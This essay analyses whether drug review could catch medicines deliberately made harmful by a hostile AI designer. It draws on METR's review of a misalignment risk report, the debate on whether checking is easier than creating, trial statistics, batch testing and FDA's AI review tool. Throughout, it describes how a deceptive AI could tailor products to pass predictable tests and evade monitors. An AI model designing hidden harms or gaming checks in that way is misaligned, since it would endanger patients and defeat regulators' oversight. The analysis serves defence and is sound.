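This would matter less if there were good reason to believe that the models companies use are harmless. The best recent evidence is an October 2026 review by METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models. It reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

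The review covers one company and does not deal specifically with medicines, but it supports treating the hostile designer as a remote danger today. It is a poor basis for trusting the models of a few years from now, because its main reason for reassurance will stop holding as models improve. A company that wants to rely on a model's good intentions would need evidence about them, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

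Drug regulators are used to sponsors whose honesty they cannot verify, but those sponsors are separate firms, whereas a few AI models could end up designing medicines for most of the industry. Suppose there are 100 AI-designed medicines, each with a 1% chance of having a hostile designer. If each came from an unrelated model, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had a hostile designer, and the most likely number would be one. If a single model designed all 100, there would be a 1% chance that all of them had a hostile designer and a 99% chance that none did.

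The average is one medicine in both cases, but the single model could cause a much larger disaster. Investigators would also have more chances to catch a model that had tampered with many medicines, and finding one of those medicines would expose the rest. A model that tampered with only one of the 100 would be harder to catch.

### Whether checking is easier than creating

A company that cannot trust its AI designer's intentions has to check the designer's work. Its scientists would then be judging a system that may be better at drug design than they are. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether such checking can succeed.

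Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the field, makes the optimistic case. He argues that checking work is usually easier than creating it, and that people rely on this whenever they delegate. Someone who couldn't build a refrigerator can still tell whether it keeps food cold. If the same is true of AI systems' work, people can hand over tasks they couldn't do themselves and still reject bad results.

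Computer science has a precise version of the idea. For a large class of problems, known as NP, anyone given a correct answer and the right supporting evidence can quickly confirm the answer. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 221 takes trial and error, but confirming that 13 × 17 = 221 takes one multiplication. The gap becomes enormous with much larger numbers. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

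John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking work is not in general easier than producing it. His example is the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. To know whether it ever stops, a checker would have to know whether arithmetic is consistent.

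Creating is easier than checking here because the creator can choose a simple case, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Many programmers, for example, find it easier to write their own code than to be sure about someone else's.

Several people objected that Wentworth had changed the meaning of checking. In the theory of NP problems, the checker receives evidence along with the answer. If a designer had to supply a proof that its program stops, the checker would only need to follow the proof, and could reject any program whose proof was too hard to follow. For example, a designer can easily multiply two large primes and hand over the result. A checker who receives only the result may be unable to tell whether it is a product of exactly two primes, but a checker who also receives the primes can confirm it quickly.

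Christiano himself replied that a checker doesn't have to settle every difficult case. He compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile barely over six inches would require precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a bigger pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that is hard to judge.

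Wentworth answered that this works only when the checker can tell that a case is difficult. A designer trying to deceive people would look for work that seemed clearly good but was not. It would search for mistakes in the checker's judgement as well as gaps in the formal tests. A drug company could reject every molecule its chemists found puzzling and still accept one they wrongly thought they understood.

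Christiano accepted that attackers have one advantage, since they can concentrate on hiding a flaw in a single place while defenders have to search everywhere. But he argued that this only makes flaws hard to find. Once someone points out a security hole in a program, others can usually confirm it easily, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work and people could check its claims. He asked for an example of a flaw that was still hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out.

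Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them. He suggested looking at jury trials and at a programming contest in which entrants write obscure code on purpose. Juries often reach unreliable verdicts even though lawyers on each side point out the other's errors, which suggests that ordinary people cannot always recognise a flaw when someone points it out. Another participant said that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, so the comparison is inconclusive.

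A more serious difficulty is that confirming a flaw is a different task from confirming that there are none. A company could spend months asking a second AI system for problems and fixing each one it found. When the system stopped finding problems, the company still wouldn't know whether any remained. The program is safe only if it has no flaws, and there may be no short piece of evidence that shows that it has none.

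Suppose a medicine could conceivably cause harm in 1,000 ways and the company can afford to investigate 50. If the designer has hidden one harm and the company chooses its 50 investigations at random, it has a 5% chance of finding that harm. If a critic lists 20 suspected harms, including the hidden one, the company will find it by investigating all 20, provided each investigation works. If the hidden harm is not on the list, the company will clear all 20 and may feel safer than it should.

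Both sides could also be partly right, because checking a design can be easier than creating it and still be very hard. If a design would take human experts 1,000 years of work to produce, and checking it takes a tenth of the effort, the company would still need 100 years of expert work to check it. For many purposes this difficulty doesn't matter. A person can buy a refrigerator with a subtle defect and be better off than if they had tried to build one. The same attitude is reasonable towards an AI-designed medicine with an ordinary imperfection, since every medicine has some. It is much less reasonable if the hidden defect could be large and deliberate.

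### Which drug tests favour the checker

Drug review involves checks of several kinds, and each fits one side of this dispute better than the other.

| Check | What it has to establish | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Binding or potency assay | The product has a particular activity | Checker |
| Identity test | A batch matches the approved product | Checker |
| Direct test for a named harm | The product does or does not cause that harm | Checker |
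| Randomised trial of benefit | Patients do better on the drug than without it | Checker, at great expense |
| Computer prediction of toxicity | A model expects no harm | Designer, if it can use or copy the model |
| Search for any harm at all | Nothing is wrong | Designer |

The binding tests of OpenAI's proteins are a good example of Christiano's argument. Advanced models produced 322 candidates, and a laboratory found which ones bound without needing to understand how any had been designed. It correctly identified the 287 failures even though the models had presumably predicted that they would bind.

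Trials of benefit work in a similar way. Doctors don't have to understand a drug's design to see that more of the treated patients recovered. A trial takes far more time and money than a laboratory test, and checking a drug can take more than creating it, since a model may propose in hours a molecule that takes years to test. In that sense Christiano's claim fails for ordinary drug development, but the difficulty is time and money. The designer's superior knowledge gives it no special advantage in judging whether patients got better.

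Tests that give the checker an advantage do so only for the property they measure, as the old heparin assay showed. A hostile designer would not need to defeat an accurate assay if regulators drew too broad a conclusion from its result.

Computer predictions are different because the checker never observes the product's effect, so a designer could search for a product that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. FDA's draft guidance reduces this danger somewhat, since it rates a model's influence as lower when other evidence supports the same conclusion. That evidence would have to come from measurements of the product, because a second model trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

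Wentworth's argument is strongest when applied to the search for any possible harm. Doctors and laboratories can usually investigate a report of a specific harm, as they did with heparin. No single study could show that a medicine harms no one in any way. Regulators have never demanded such proof, and for medicines with accidental faults they haven't needed to, because their list already includes the most common kinds of harm.

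One practical response is to accept only designs that are easy to check. Websites do something similar when they let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols but refuse raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it can be difficult to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. A drug company could tell its AI system to stay close to medicines with a long record of use and to explain every departure from them. Its chemists could then compare each new design with a familiar product, as laboratories already do with biosimilars.

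The drawback would be greatest where AI design is most valuable. A rule that favours familiar molecules would probably exclude the new kind of Alzheimer's drug in Epstein and Niazi's example, and patients with no effective treatment might reasonably prefer to accept the risk.

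## What a clean clinical trial proves, whoever designed the product

In a clinical trial, volunteers take a medicine and doctors record what happens to them. The result does not depend on what the designer intended. If the medicine seriously injured one person in a hundred within days, about 200 of 20,000 volunteers would be hurt, whether or not the designer meant to harm them.

The strongest argument for existing review is that a trial is hard for a hostile designer to prepare for. Epstein and Niazi explain in their Petrie-Flom Center article that trials take years because patients differ in age, genetics, illness, diet, earlier treatment and other ways that nobody fully understands. The designer would have to foresee how a product would affect thousands of such people, which is much harder than predicting the result of an assay.

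### Random assignment, blinding and the safety board

FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) explains that *random assignment* tends to make the treated and comparison groups similar in everything that affects the outcome, including factors nobody has thought of. Without it, doctors might give the new medicine to their healthier patients, which would make it look safer than it is.

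Without *blinding*, the expectations of patients, doctors and the sponsor's trial staff could influence how patients are cared for, how ambiguous symptoms are judged and which data are left out.

Blinding prevents the people running a trial from seeing harm build up in one group. Many trials therefore have an independent safety board, which FDA calls a *data monitoring committee*. According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the board's members are often the only people who see the results by group during the trial. One heart attack in an older volunteer reveals little about the medicine, but 30 in one group and 10 in the other would be a warning. The board can then advise the sponsor to change or stop the trial.

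A dishonest sponsor could undermine all three safeguards. Either the sponsor or an independent party may hold the list of assignments. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the sponsor is responsible for making, coding and labelling the medicine and the placebo. It appoints the safety board and can reject the board's advice. American rules require a board only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent, though FDA strongly recommends one whenever volunteers are at risk of death or serious illness.

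Some rules limit the sponsor's control. Under the EMA guideline, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that investigators enter, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". The sponsor should also keep enough of the product to retest it if necessary. After the trial, FDA can ask for the safety board's records and the data behind its interim analyses.

When an honest company tests a product designed by an untrusted AI, its staff and outside doctors assign the patients, label the doses and record the results, so the designer has no influence over these steps. The company would lose this advantage if it let the same AI system run the assignment, clean the data or write the analysis.

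### The rule of three

A harm may still be possible even if nobody in a trial suffers it. The *rule of three* is a quick way to calculate how common it could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

Suppose a medicine harms each person with probability *p*, independently of the others. One person escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

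(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial of *n* people had no cases, statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on the true rate, because a trial that size would have had a better than 95% chance of including at least one case if the rate were higher.

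For a trial in which 20,000 people receive a vaccine, the bound is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. At that rate, vaccinating a billion people would harm 150,000 of them. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the trial cannot rule out 150,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the possible number harmed rises to 230,000.

The rule works only for a harm distinctive enough that doctors would recognise a single case. For illnesses that also occur without the vaccine, reviewers have to compare the two groups, which is less precise. Suppose an illness normally affects 1% of people during the trial, and 200 cases occur in each of two groups of 20,000. Although the counts are equal, chance variation leaves a 95% upper bound of about 33 extra cases caused by the vaccine, or 16 in 10,000. This is eleven times the bound for a distinctive harm.

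### When the bound holds against a hostile designer

Nothing in the derivation depends on who designed the product or why. Like the risk limit in an election audit, the bound applies to an attacker as well as to an accident, provided that certain conditions hold:

- **The product on sale is the product tested.** A company that tested one product and sold another would make the trial irrelevant. Honest manufacturing can also vary. If a trial used five batches and none caused harm, up to 45% of all batches could still be faulty, however many volunteers received doses from those five.
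- **The participants resemble later recipients.** If only 400 of the 20,000 vaccinated volunteers are over 80, the bound for that age group is 3/400, or 75 in 10,000. If none are over 80, the trial provides no bound for them at all.
- **The harm would appear during the follow-up.** A trial that lasts six months cannot reveal an injury that first appears after two years.
- **The designer controls neither the assignment nor the records.** Otherwise the designer could hide cases or move them to the other group.

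A regulator can do a lot to enforce some of these conditions by comparing samples from the trial with the product on sale and insisting that people independent of the designer keep the records. But no trial can include every kind of patient or last for a lifetime. FDA acknowledges that no single trial can fully represent future users, because the trial's location, its date and the practices of particular clinics may affect the results. *The Safety of mRNA-1273, BNT162b2 and JNJ-78436735 COVID-19 Vaccines* lists strict entry rules and short follow-up among the reasons late-stage vaccine trials can miss rare or serious harms.

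### Extrapolating beyond the trial

Reviewers fill these gaps with experience of other medicines. EMA's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the international guideline on how many people a sponsor should test, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It bases its standards partly on "previous experience" with side effects. Most seem to begin in the first few months of treatment, so the guideline asks for far fewer people at longer durations. The 3% figure in the table below comes from the guideline, and the other bounds follow from the same rule.

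| Length of treatment | People expected | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short-term | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 300 to 600 | 0.5% to 1% |
| 1 year | 100 | 3% |
| Longer | No set number | No set bound |

Patients may take such a drug for twenty years. When FDA approves it, the agency relies on the later years to resemble the first. Trials that follow the guideline are not expected to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. *Number of patients studied prior to approval of new medicines* (2013) also notes that few long-term data exist when a medicine is approved.

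FDA used the same reasoning for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. For emergency authorisation, it asked sponsors to follow participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose. Moncef Slaoui, chief scientist of the US government's vaccine programme, said this period was based on experience with other vaccines. According to Citeline's *US FDA’s Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*, he cited an FDA analysis finding that 90% of vaccine-related adverse events occur within 42 days.

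A median follow-up of two months means that about half the participants were followed for less time than that. If 20,000 people received the vaccine, investigators might have watched only 10,000 of them for two months, so the bound for a distinctive harm that takes that long to appear would be 3 in 10,000. RAPS reported that FDA's Peter Marks called the standard "not perfect" and said monitoring would continue after the vaccines were in use.

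Reviewers also extrapolate between doses and patient groups. If higher and lower doses caused no trouble, they may accept a dose in between that few volunteers received. They may assume that a medicine tested on 70-year-olds will behave similarly in 80-year-olds. These assumptions are reasonable for honestly designed products of a familiar type, which usually behave alike.

The EMA guideline calls for larger or longer studies when there is particular reason to expect late harm. The reason may come from animal studies, from similar drugs or from properties of the drug that have caused trouble before. These warnings all depend on known patterns, so a hostile designer's product that showed none of those patterns would need only the ordinary amount of testing.

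### Why the same clean result can mean less

*Bayesian* statistics describes this reliance on experience precisely. An analyst starts with a *prior*, which is what they believe before seeing the data, and then updates it using the data.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, apply this method to a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's.

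But an analyst may expect the new agent to resemble the old one. In the example, the analyst begins with an average estimate of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and is 95% sure that the new rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022%, and the analyst is 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%. This limit is sixteen times lower than the one from the rule of three. Both limits use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's prior.

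Analysts cannot avoid this by choosing a supposedly neutral prior. Winkler and colleagues show that several common neutral priors give very different answers when there have been no cases. They recommend using everything known about the product, and warn that a bound that looks cautious can mislead.

Their warning comes from a real case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. An estimate based on all the available information gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" figure had understated her risk. Similarly, a regulator that treated 150,000 possible injuries as a forecast might reject a vaccine that would save many more lives.

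This is good advice for an honest product. It is harder to follow when the designer may be hostile, because the old agent's record is a poor guide to a new agent designed to resemble it only in tests.

A second example shows how a hostile designer affects the extrapolation. Suppose that 90% of products that cause late harm by accident show some sign of trouble during a trial, that a hostile designer can always avoid such signs, and that harmless products always have clean trials.

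| Type of product | Products entering trials | Products with a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,890 | 9,890 |
| Late harm by accident | 100 | 10 |
| Late harm by design | 10 | 10 |

A clean trial cuts the chance of late harm from 1% to 0.1% for the honest products, so it is good evidence about years the trial did not cover. A hostile designer's product would have had a clean trial anyway, so the result is no evidence about those years.

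The trials are still well worth doing, since they reduce the share of products that are harmful from 1.1% to 0.2%. But hostile designs make up 9% of the harmful products before the trials and half of them afterwards, because the trials remove most of the products that are harmful by accident.

Current AI systems often fail even to design a protein that binds to its target, so it is too pessimistic for now to assume that a hostile designer always succeeds. If half of the ten hostile designs showed a sign of trouble, trials would catch five. A clean trial would then be some evidence that a product is safe even if its designer was hostile, though much weaker evidence than it is for an honest product.

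### What larger, longer and more varied trials buy

Doubling the number of people who receive a medicine halves the bound. To lower it from 1.5 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a vaccine trial would need 300,000 vaccinated people instead of 20,000. At $5,000 per extra person, the increase would cost $1.4 billion, not counting a larger comparison group. That might be worth the money for a vaccine that a billion people will receive, because the number of distinctive injuries the trial could miss would fall from 150,000 to 10,000. A trial that large would be impossible for a disease with 50,000 patients.

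A larger trial also exposes more volunteers to a product that may be harmful, and it cannot detect harms that appear after it ends. Only a longer trial can, but that delays the benefits. If a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a day in an epidemic, extending the follow-up from two months to six before approving it would lead to about 120,000 deaths that the vaccine could have prevented. For a new treatment for a mild condition that existing drugs already control, a delay of four months or even several years would do much less damage.

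Long studies can also be harder to interpret, because they often lack a comparison group observed over the same period. Regulators can avoid some of the delay by approving a drug while its trial continues, but other patients then receive the drug before the results are known. The EMA guideline let sponsors in Europe submit their one-year data after approval, while the United States and Japan required the data beforehand.

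Trials with more varied patients reduce the need to extrapolate from one kind of patient to another. The FDA finalised guidance on broader participation in December 2025, but *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation* (Miller and Yang, 2026) reports that many gaps remain for older adults, minority groups and people with several illnesses. In July 2026 the agency also recommended looser entry rules for cancer trials. Fewer than 5% of cancer patients in treatment take part in trials, according to *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* (Eglovitch, 2026).

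The more patients differ, the more of them a trial needs to measure a medicine's benefit precisely. Each group also has its own bound. If a trial divides 20,000 vaccinated people equally among 20 groups, the bound for a harm confined to one group is 3/1,000, or 30 in 10,000.

Even so, a designer would find it harder to predict results in 20 different groups than in one. A regulator could make this harder still by choosing some of the groups and trial sites after the sponsor has finalized the product. That would cost far less than a trial of 300,000 people, but the regulator could choose only from groups that doctors could ethically include, and patients would still have to volunteer.

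## Which steps of drug review still work against a hostile designer

In each of the earlier cases, a check worked only while some assumption held. The table compares those assumptions and shows whether what exposed each problem would also expose a harmful medicine whose data are true.

| Case | What the check assumed | What exposed the problem | Would that expose a harmful product with true data? |
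|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | The company's records describe tests it really ran | An employee, then inspectors who knew where to look | No. No employee would know, and the records would match |
| Contract laboratories | Each blood sample came from the volunteer named on it | Comparisons of data, and new measurements of stored plasma | The comparisons would not. New measurements might, if they covered a new property |
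| Heparin | Anything with the right potency is heparin | Reactions in patients, then tests of structure | The reactions might. Tests of structure need a trustworthy sample for comparison |
| Volkswagen | A car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory | Measurements on ordinary roads | Yes, if investigators measured the right effect |
| Voting machines | Certified software counts correctly | No known attack, but experts argued for a paper record | A hand count exposes a false total, but medicine has no record as exact as a ballot |

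### What made a check hold

Checks held up against deception when the designer could not predict them, they measured the effect that mattered, and someone independent ran them. One or two of these properties were not enough. EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen and measured the right pollutant, but its driving cycles were public and therefore predictable. An independent laboratory could have run a surprise potency test on the adulterated heparin and still passed it, because potency was the wrong thing to measure. Ranbaxy's stability tests measured the right thing, but the company ran them itself. The road tests in California had all three properties, as does a risk-limiting audit of paper ballots.

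A regulator can be unpredictable without keeping its methods secret. It could publish a long list of tests and draw a few by lot once the sponsor has handed over the final product, much as election officials draw ballots for an audit only after locking the scanner's records. Suppose the list has 20 tests and a designer can prepare a product for any 15 of them. If the regulator draws three, there is a 60% chance that the designer is unprepared for at least one. The regulator runs three tests instead of 20, and every sponsor faces the same rules. The draw would not help against a designer who could prepare for all 20.

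Measuring the effect that matters is harder, because the regulator may not know which harm to look for. It can count broad outcomes, such as deaths from any cause, but these counts are less sensitive. Suppose a trial has two groups of 20,000 people, and 100 in each group would die during the trial whatever they took. If the medicine kills one more person in every 1,000 who take it, reviewers would expect 120 deaths in the group taking it and 100 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if the 20 extra deaths all had the same rare cause, which normally kills one person in each group, reviewers who knew to count it would expect 21 deaths against one and would almost certainly notice the difference.

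A tester must be independent of the sponsor to guard against fraud, but independent of the AI to guard against a hostile AI designer. An honest company's own laboratory can therefore test a drug designed by an AI, as long as it does not use that AI to plan or interpret the tests.

### Rating the steps of review

Nobody is known to have tested drug review against a hostile designer, so the ratings in the last column below are inferred from the cases and from what each step measures. They assume that an honest company submits true data about a product that an AI system deliberately designed to be harmful. "Strong" means a step would probably catch the problem or keep it small, "moderate" means it sometimes would, and "weak" means it rarely would.

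| Step | Honest error | Fraud | Hostile designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of records | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Statistical screens | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Published assays | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Identity tests by several methods | Strong | Strong | Weak for the design, strong for a batch that someone altered later |
| Official batch release | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| The regulator's own unannounced tests | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
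| Manufacture by an independent party | Moderate | Moderate | Weak for the design, moderate for additions in the factory |
| Randomised trials | Strong | Moderate | Strong for harms frequent and early enough for the trial to show |
| Staged introduction | Strong | Moderate | Strong for harms that appear during a stage |
| Monitoring after approval | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Auditors are good at finding honest mistakes, because people rarely hide them, but are worse at finding fraud. The FDA passed Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in 2004 and found the refrigerators only after Thakur had told it what to look for. Statistical screens can detect both accidental sample mix-ups and invented data, but a suspicious pattern seldom shows which of the two occurred.

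Neither step will find a problem if the data are true, but both still matter because a clean trial is evidence only if it took place as described. A regulator that dropped audits because they cannot detect a hostile design would lose its reason to trust the trials.

Published assays catch honest errors well because a batch spoiled by accident was not designed to pass them. A dishonest sponsor can invent the results, and a hostile designer can run the same assays in advance and adjust the drug to pass them.

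Identity tests by several methods would have caught the adulterated heparin if honest laboratories had run them. Devlin and colleagues explain that the American standard's limits on chain length are also meant to stop manufacturers from blending failed lots into good ones. The tests can raise false alarms, because genuine heparin in a different salt form may look unusual. They would not catch harm designed into a new medicine, because the approved reference sample would contain it too.

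The regulator's own unannounced tests work better because they don't have to repeat the sponsor's tests. The closest examples are FDA's measurements of Sotret and of the stored rivaroxaban plasma. Unannounced tests are still rated only moderate against a hostile designer because the regulator has to choose the right property to measure.

### Batch release

Vaccines vary from batch to batch, so many countries have a government laboratory check each batch before sale. Britain has tested biological medicines this way since a 1925 law, according to *National control laboratory independent lot testing of COVID-19 vaccines* (Rose, Stickings and colleagues, 2021).

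The European Union's system runs in parallel with the manufacturer's own checks, as Milne, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*, describe:

1. The manufacturer sends samples to an official laboratory when it begins its own quality tests.
2. The laboratory runs a selection of the tests in the approved dossier.
3. The manufacturer sends its own results, and the laboratory reviews them.
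4. If both sets of results meet the approved specification, the laboratory issues a certificate that the other member states accept.

The law allows the laboratories 60 days to check a batch, but they usually need one to seven working days after the manufacturer's results arrive. Between December 2020 and July 2022 they checked more than 2,750 batches of COVID-19 vaccine, containing billions of doses. They certified the first batch of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine the day after the vaccine was authorised.

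Milne and colleagues report that the checks did not delay the supply of any batch to the public. Several of these researchers work for the laboratories or the body that coordinates them, so they are reporting on their own system. But the laboratories found faults and rejected a small number of batches. In one early batch, some vials were less potent than the specification allowed. Regulators rejected part of the batch, and the manufacturer improved its test.

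Batch release also makes it harder to invent test results, provided the samples represent the batch. In the European system, the manufacturer sends the samples and may choose the laboratory, which must be independent and pass outside audits. *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration* describes stricter rules from 2017, which require provincial regulators to designate the institutions and staff who take samples. China adopted them because samples had differed in effectiveness from the vaccines in stock. The World Health Organization selects the lots itself when it retests vaccines that it has approved for purchase by UN agencies.

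Testing everything is impractical. After a scandal at the Chinese vaccine maker Changsheng, a senior government scientist said vaccines would expire if they all had to undergo efficacy testing.

Batch release as it works now would be unlikely to stop a hostile designer, because its tests establish that a batch matches the approved product but cannot show that the product is harmless. Official laboratories adopt the manufacturer's methods, and the list of tests is public. For mRNA vaccines it consists of appearance, identity, potency and integrity. Rose and colleagues add that no independently established reference materials existed for quality control of the COVID-19 vaccines, so manufacturers often supplied them.

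*Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing* reports a survey in which 22 of 29 national laboratories repeated tests that the manufacturer had already performed on vaccines and other biological products made in their country. Repeating a test is a good way to catch false results, but a design that passes once will usually pass again. The laboratories would have to run different tests to learn anything new about the design.

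The laboratories that release vaccine batches already have much of the equipment and skill for extra tests. Britain's laboratory, for example, helped the drug company GSK develop a better safety test for a meningitis vaccine. European laboratories released about 5,200 batches of vaccine in 2021, so one or two extra tests a year for each product would probably add little to their work. No regulator is known to have tried this as a defence against hostile design.

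### A second factory

A regulator could also require a separate company to make the medicine from written instructions. COVID-19 vaccine makers used many contract plants, but they did so to increase output. That such plants would also work as a safeguard is an inference.

If two factories with different staff, software and suppliers followed the same instructions, laboratories could compare the products, and an unexplained difference might reveal a mistake, an adulterant or an ingredient missing from the instructions. The suppliers must be separate because two manufacturers that bought crude heparin from the same dealers in 2007 could both have received the adulterant, and their products might have matched.

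If the harm were in the instructions, both factories would reproduce it, so a second factory is a poor use of money if hostile design is the only worry. But a vaccine for hundreds of millions of people may need several factories anyway, and comparing their products would then cost little.

### Introducing a medicine in stages

A randomised trial is the strongest step before approval, but it can miss harms that are rare or appear late.

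Staged introduction extends the trial. A regulator lets a limited number of people receive the approved product, waits, and examines the results before letting more people have it. Suppose a medicine causes a distinctive injury within three months in one person out of 10,000. A trial that gave it to 20,000 people would have a 14% chance of producing no cases, and one or two cases might not convince anyone. If 50 million people then took the medicine at once, 5,000 would be injured. If only 50,000 people took it in the first stage, about five would be injured, and the chance of no cases would be below 1%.

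Ghana, Kenya and Malawi used this approach for the malaria vaccine RTS,S. In its late-stage trial, meningitis and cerebral malaria had been more common among vaccinated children, and there may have been more deaths among vaccinated girls. In 2019 the three countries began a pilot in 158 areas and chose at random which would receive the vaccine first. The areas that waited served as a comparison group, which ordinary monitoring after approval often lacks. Researchers found no evidence that the vaccine had increased meningitis, cerebral malaria or deaths. Early results contributed to the World Health Organization's 2021 decision to recommend wider use.

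The pilot responded to specific warnings. A regulator worried about hostile design would have to introduce a medicine in stages even when the trial had gone perfectly, which is harder to justify to people waiting for it. Starting with the patients who would benefit most would reduce the harm from waiting. But they are often the sickest, so doctors would find it harder to tell the medicine's effects from those of the disease.

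A staged introduction could also reveal that a fraudulent medicine does not work, if investigators compare areas that have it with areas that do not. It would be less useful against a fraudulent generic that is an adequate copy.

### Monitoring and recall

Monitoring after approval can cover every kind of patient for as long as the medicine is in use. In November 2026, RAPS's *This Week* reported that the FDA had warned of a rare eye condition caused by GLP-1 products, diabetes and weight-loss drugs that millions of people take.

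Monitoring is only moderately reliable against any of the three threats, because someone has to notice the harm first. Noticing the harm from the adulterated heparin took about 20 months.

The regulator then has to stop further doses and find the people who have already received the product. FDA struggled with both during the heparin crisis, because few death reports identified the batch and a wider recall risked a shortage.

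Regulators can prepare for both tasks, whatever the cause of the harm, by requiring hospitals to record which batch each patient receives and by encouraging a second supplier. For an AI-designed medicine, it would make sense for the alternative to come from a different designer, since a second factory making the same design would also have to stop production.

### When the checkers also use AI

The ratings apply when the hostile designer takes no part in the checks. That is becoming harder to guarantee, because AI systems can also write trial protocols, predict toxicity, analyse results and help the regulator's reviewers.

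FDA launched an internal AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 and opened it to all staff. Version 4.0, released on 6 May 2026, can generate documents, analyse data and run custom agents. On the same day, FDA announced that it had merged more than 40 data sources and systems into a platform called HALO, which it has begun to connect to Elsa.

*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that FDA introduced Elsa for tasks such as summarising adverse events, reviewing trial protocols and identifying high-priority targets for inspection. The first version sometimes invented studies or misrepresented research. FDA says human experts now verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs.

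That promise depends on having enough experts. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, though it began rehiring some the next month. In November 2026 Bilodeau reported that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs. Athni also warns that errors may spread through the connected systems and that reviewers who rely on summaries may lose the skill to spot mistakes.

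Omissions are particularly hard to spot. A reviewer can look up a study that Elsa mentions and find that it does not exist, but has to read the originals to notice a missing report. Reading a random sample would help. If an AI system misdescribed or left out 40 of 1,000 reports, a reviewer who read 60 originals chosen at random would have a 92% chance of reading at least one of those 40. As in an election audit, the reviewer should draw the sample after the system has finished its summary. FDA could also choose some inspections at random, so that nobody with a similar model could predict them all.

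A more serious concern is that the designer and the reviewer's tool might share blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, 5% do, and if both are the same model, nearly 10% may. Athni reports that FDA moved its review tool, Elsa, from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. A company might design a drug with a model from the same family. It is unknown whether this would weaken FDA's review, but sponsors and regulators could reduce the risk by disclosing which models they use and keeping them different.

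Using different developers only partly solves the problem. Rivest and Wack considered a similar idea for voting machines, in which systems from two vendors would each keep an electronic record for the voter to check. They recommended against it because the rule would be hard to enforce and both records would still depend on software. They preferred a record the voter could check directly. In drug review, the nearest equivalents of such a record are a doctor's examination, an instrument's raw readings and a stored sample that another laboratory can measure.

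An AI system's analysis of a trial is much easier to check than a protocol it writes. An independent statistician can repeat the analysis from the raw data with a separate program. But if the system writes the protocol, it influences which harms the trial measures and how long doctors follow the patients, and nobody can later analyse data that the trial never collected. Specialists who have not relied on the designer's advice should therefore decide both.

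FDA's plans for AI in trials are at an early stage. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the agency to explain the aims of a proposed pilot programme and set up a governance structure with specific goals and measures. Sponsors are already using AI, and RAPS's *DIA* reports that FDA officials said in June that more submissions now combine it with data from ordinary medical care. Such data can provide an independent check on a medicine, but the check is less independent if the designer's own AI system chooses and analyses the data.

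### From animal tests to computer models

On 21 September 2026, FDA issued a direct final rule that replaces "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests" (FDA, 2026). The rule makes clear that sponsors can use human cells, organs-on-chips and computer models where appropriate to show that a drug is safe enough to try in people. It does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. FDA also published a database with 25 examples of the new methods.

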